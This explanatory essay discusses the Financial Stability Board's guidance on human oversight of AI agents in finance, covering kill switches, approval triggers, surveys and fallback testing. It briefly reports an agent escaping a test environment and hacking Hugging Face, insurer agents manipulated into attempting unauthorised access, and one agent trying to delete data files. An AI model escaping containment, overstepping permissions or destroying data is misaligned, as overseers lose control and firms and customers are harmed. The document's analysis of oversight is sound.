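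The request for principles instead of fixed rules has some merit, even though it comes from a body whose members would have to pay to comply with such rules. A rule requiring human approval for every payment above €10,000 would be too strict for a bank that pays suppliers millions each day and too loose for one whose customers rarely spend €500. But under principles, two banks can both call their oversight proportionate when only one has checked whether it works.

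Two other replies pointed to gaps. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, accepted that continuous human monitoring of agents has practical limits, but objected that the draft treated oversight purely as an internal control. It wanted the FSB to address what happens when an agent's action affects a customer's payment rights. A bank may stop its agent within a minute, but by then a customer's rent money may already have gone to the wrong account.

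Stephen T, who responded as an individual, wanted kill switches for agents to have a time limit, running from the decision to deactivate an agent until it is fully deactivated. An agent may have opened several sessions, used separate passwords for different tools, and passed some of its permissions to other agents. If it has handed work to four agents and staff revoke only its own access, those four can keep running. He therefore wanted deactivation to cancel all of these permissions, and firms to rehearse it as they rehearse disaster recovery. Rehearsing deactivation against a time limit is a better test than checking that a switch exists, and staff can do it without understanding what the agents were doing.

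The FSB published its final text on 15 October. It strengthened the recommendations on agents after the consultation, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. The FSB recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that they oversee higher-risk uses more closely. It dropped its earlier suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

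The removal makes practical sense. A manager can tell a new employee to ask before doing anything unusual, because the two will roughly agree on what is unusual. An agent may not share that understanding, and if it decides for itself when to ask, the control depends on the judgement it is supposed to check. A trigger is therefore safer if another system enforces it, for example by holding every payment above €50,000 until a person releases it.

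Regulators had reason to be cautious. In July, according to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The final text also includes a case from a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

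The October text is compatible with Breeden's view, because a trigger selects a few actions for people to approve and leaves the rest to automatic limits and monitoring. How well this works depends on how many actions the trigger selects. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each one selected. If a trigger at €50,000 selects 1 percent of them, the 20 reviews take a little over three hours. If lowering the trigger to €5,000 selects 15 percent, the 300 reviews take 50 hours. Six or seven people could do them in a day, but most of the requests would be routine, so approval fatigue would be a risk.

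The FSB's practices remain voluntary, as GFMA had wanted, though national regulators can use them when they question a bank. The 12 headings cover governance, testing, human oversight and outside suppliers, and DIGIT reports that the final text also names loss of workforce skills as a risk.

### What firms say they do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK financial firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024). Three quarters already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. According to the FSB's June draft, adoption appears to have accelerated since 2024.

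The 2 percent is also easy to misread because it is a share of uses, not decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI uses. One screens a million card payments a day autonomously, and the other 49 each produce 1,000 recommendations a day for staff to approve. Only 2 percent of the uses are fully autonomous, but they account for about 95 percent of the decisions. A regulator would have to ask for both shares to find out how much people still decide.

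A 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer gives a more worrying picture of stop controls, though it did not measure how many institutions lack them. According to Stephen T's summary, the company asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI-related risk their institution was least prepared for. Of these, 79 (34.35 percent) chose kill-switch protocols and 87 (37.83 percent) chose reporting an AI failure to regulators, a combined 72 percent.

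These numbers don't show how many banks lack a kill switch. A respondent could choose that answer because their bank has a switch but no agreed procedure for using it. Another, whose bank has no switch, could choose regulatory reporting because that is in an even worse state. The figures also count individual respondents, not banks. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and services to banks, which gives it a commercial interest in finding them unprepared. The result is still a reason for a bank to test its own switch, since a third of the respondents named this as the weakest point.

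Self-reports are least reliable on the questions that matter most in a failure. A manager can accurately report that the firm has a stop button, a trained overseer and a written fallback plan, but may not know that the button takes 20 minutes to reach every server, or that the only person who knows the old procedure retires next month. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the FSB, reports that independent assessors see a gap between what organisations attest to and what they have in place. EthicAI sells such assessments and so has an interest in the claim, but Citigroup's warning box shows how such a gap can arise. The firm could truthfully have reported in a survey that its traders saw a warning before every unusually large order.

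### Whether anyone tests the fallback at full volume

Regulators increasingly require firms to test recovery, but mostly the recovery of their computers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms since January 2025 to test their computer continuity plans at least once a year. In Britain, banks and other firms share a library of severe but plausible scenarios. According to the FSB's draft, the 2026 edition includes one in which an attacker uses AI to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit large-scale fraud. Such an exercise can test whether managers know whom to call, but it does little to show how many payments staff could process by hand in an afternoon unless they actually process some.

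North American electricity standards require control rooms to run from their backup facilities for at least two continuous hours every year. Power stations chosen to restart the grid without outside supply must be tested at least every three years, and field staff with special switching tasks in a restoration need at least two hours of training every two years. But restoring power in Spain took almost 16 hours, so a crew that trained only to these minimums would not have practised staying alert for that long.

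Britain has set a standard that by the end of 2026 its grid operator should be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours of a complete blackout. Companies can use this standard to work out how much capacity to build, but they can demonstrate compliance only through simulations and tests of separate parts, because a full test would require blacking out the country.

A bank could test manual loan review more easily, since it can use copies of old applications without affecting customers. None of the financial rules described above requires it to have clerks work through a normal day's volume. A bank that receives 1,000 applications a day and has 20 clerks could start by giving one clerk 50 files and seeing how many she finishes in a day. If she finishes 15, the bank can expect to handle about 300 a day.

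This estimate could still be much too high. At Swanwick, a test of one person at one terminal would not have revealed the delay caused by the shared printer. The bank's equivalent might be the one manager who has to sign every large loan, or an archive that 10 people can search at once but 20 cannot. The bank can find such bottlenecks only by having everyone work at the same time, long enough for a queue to build up.

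When work exceeds manual capacity, the fallback to test is usually another machine. Breeden asked whether key firms should have completely separate systems to switch to, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. She also suggested arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, and pointed to the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. The receiving bank would need to prove that its systems could handle both banks' customers at a busy hour, and its staff would need to practise the switch before a real emergency.
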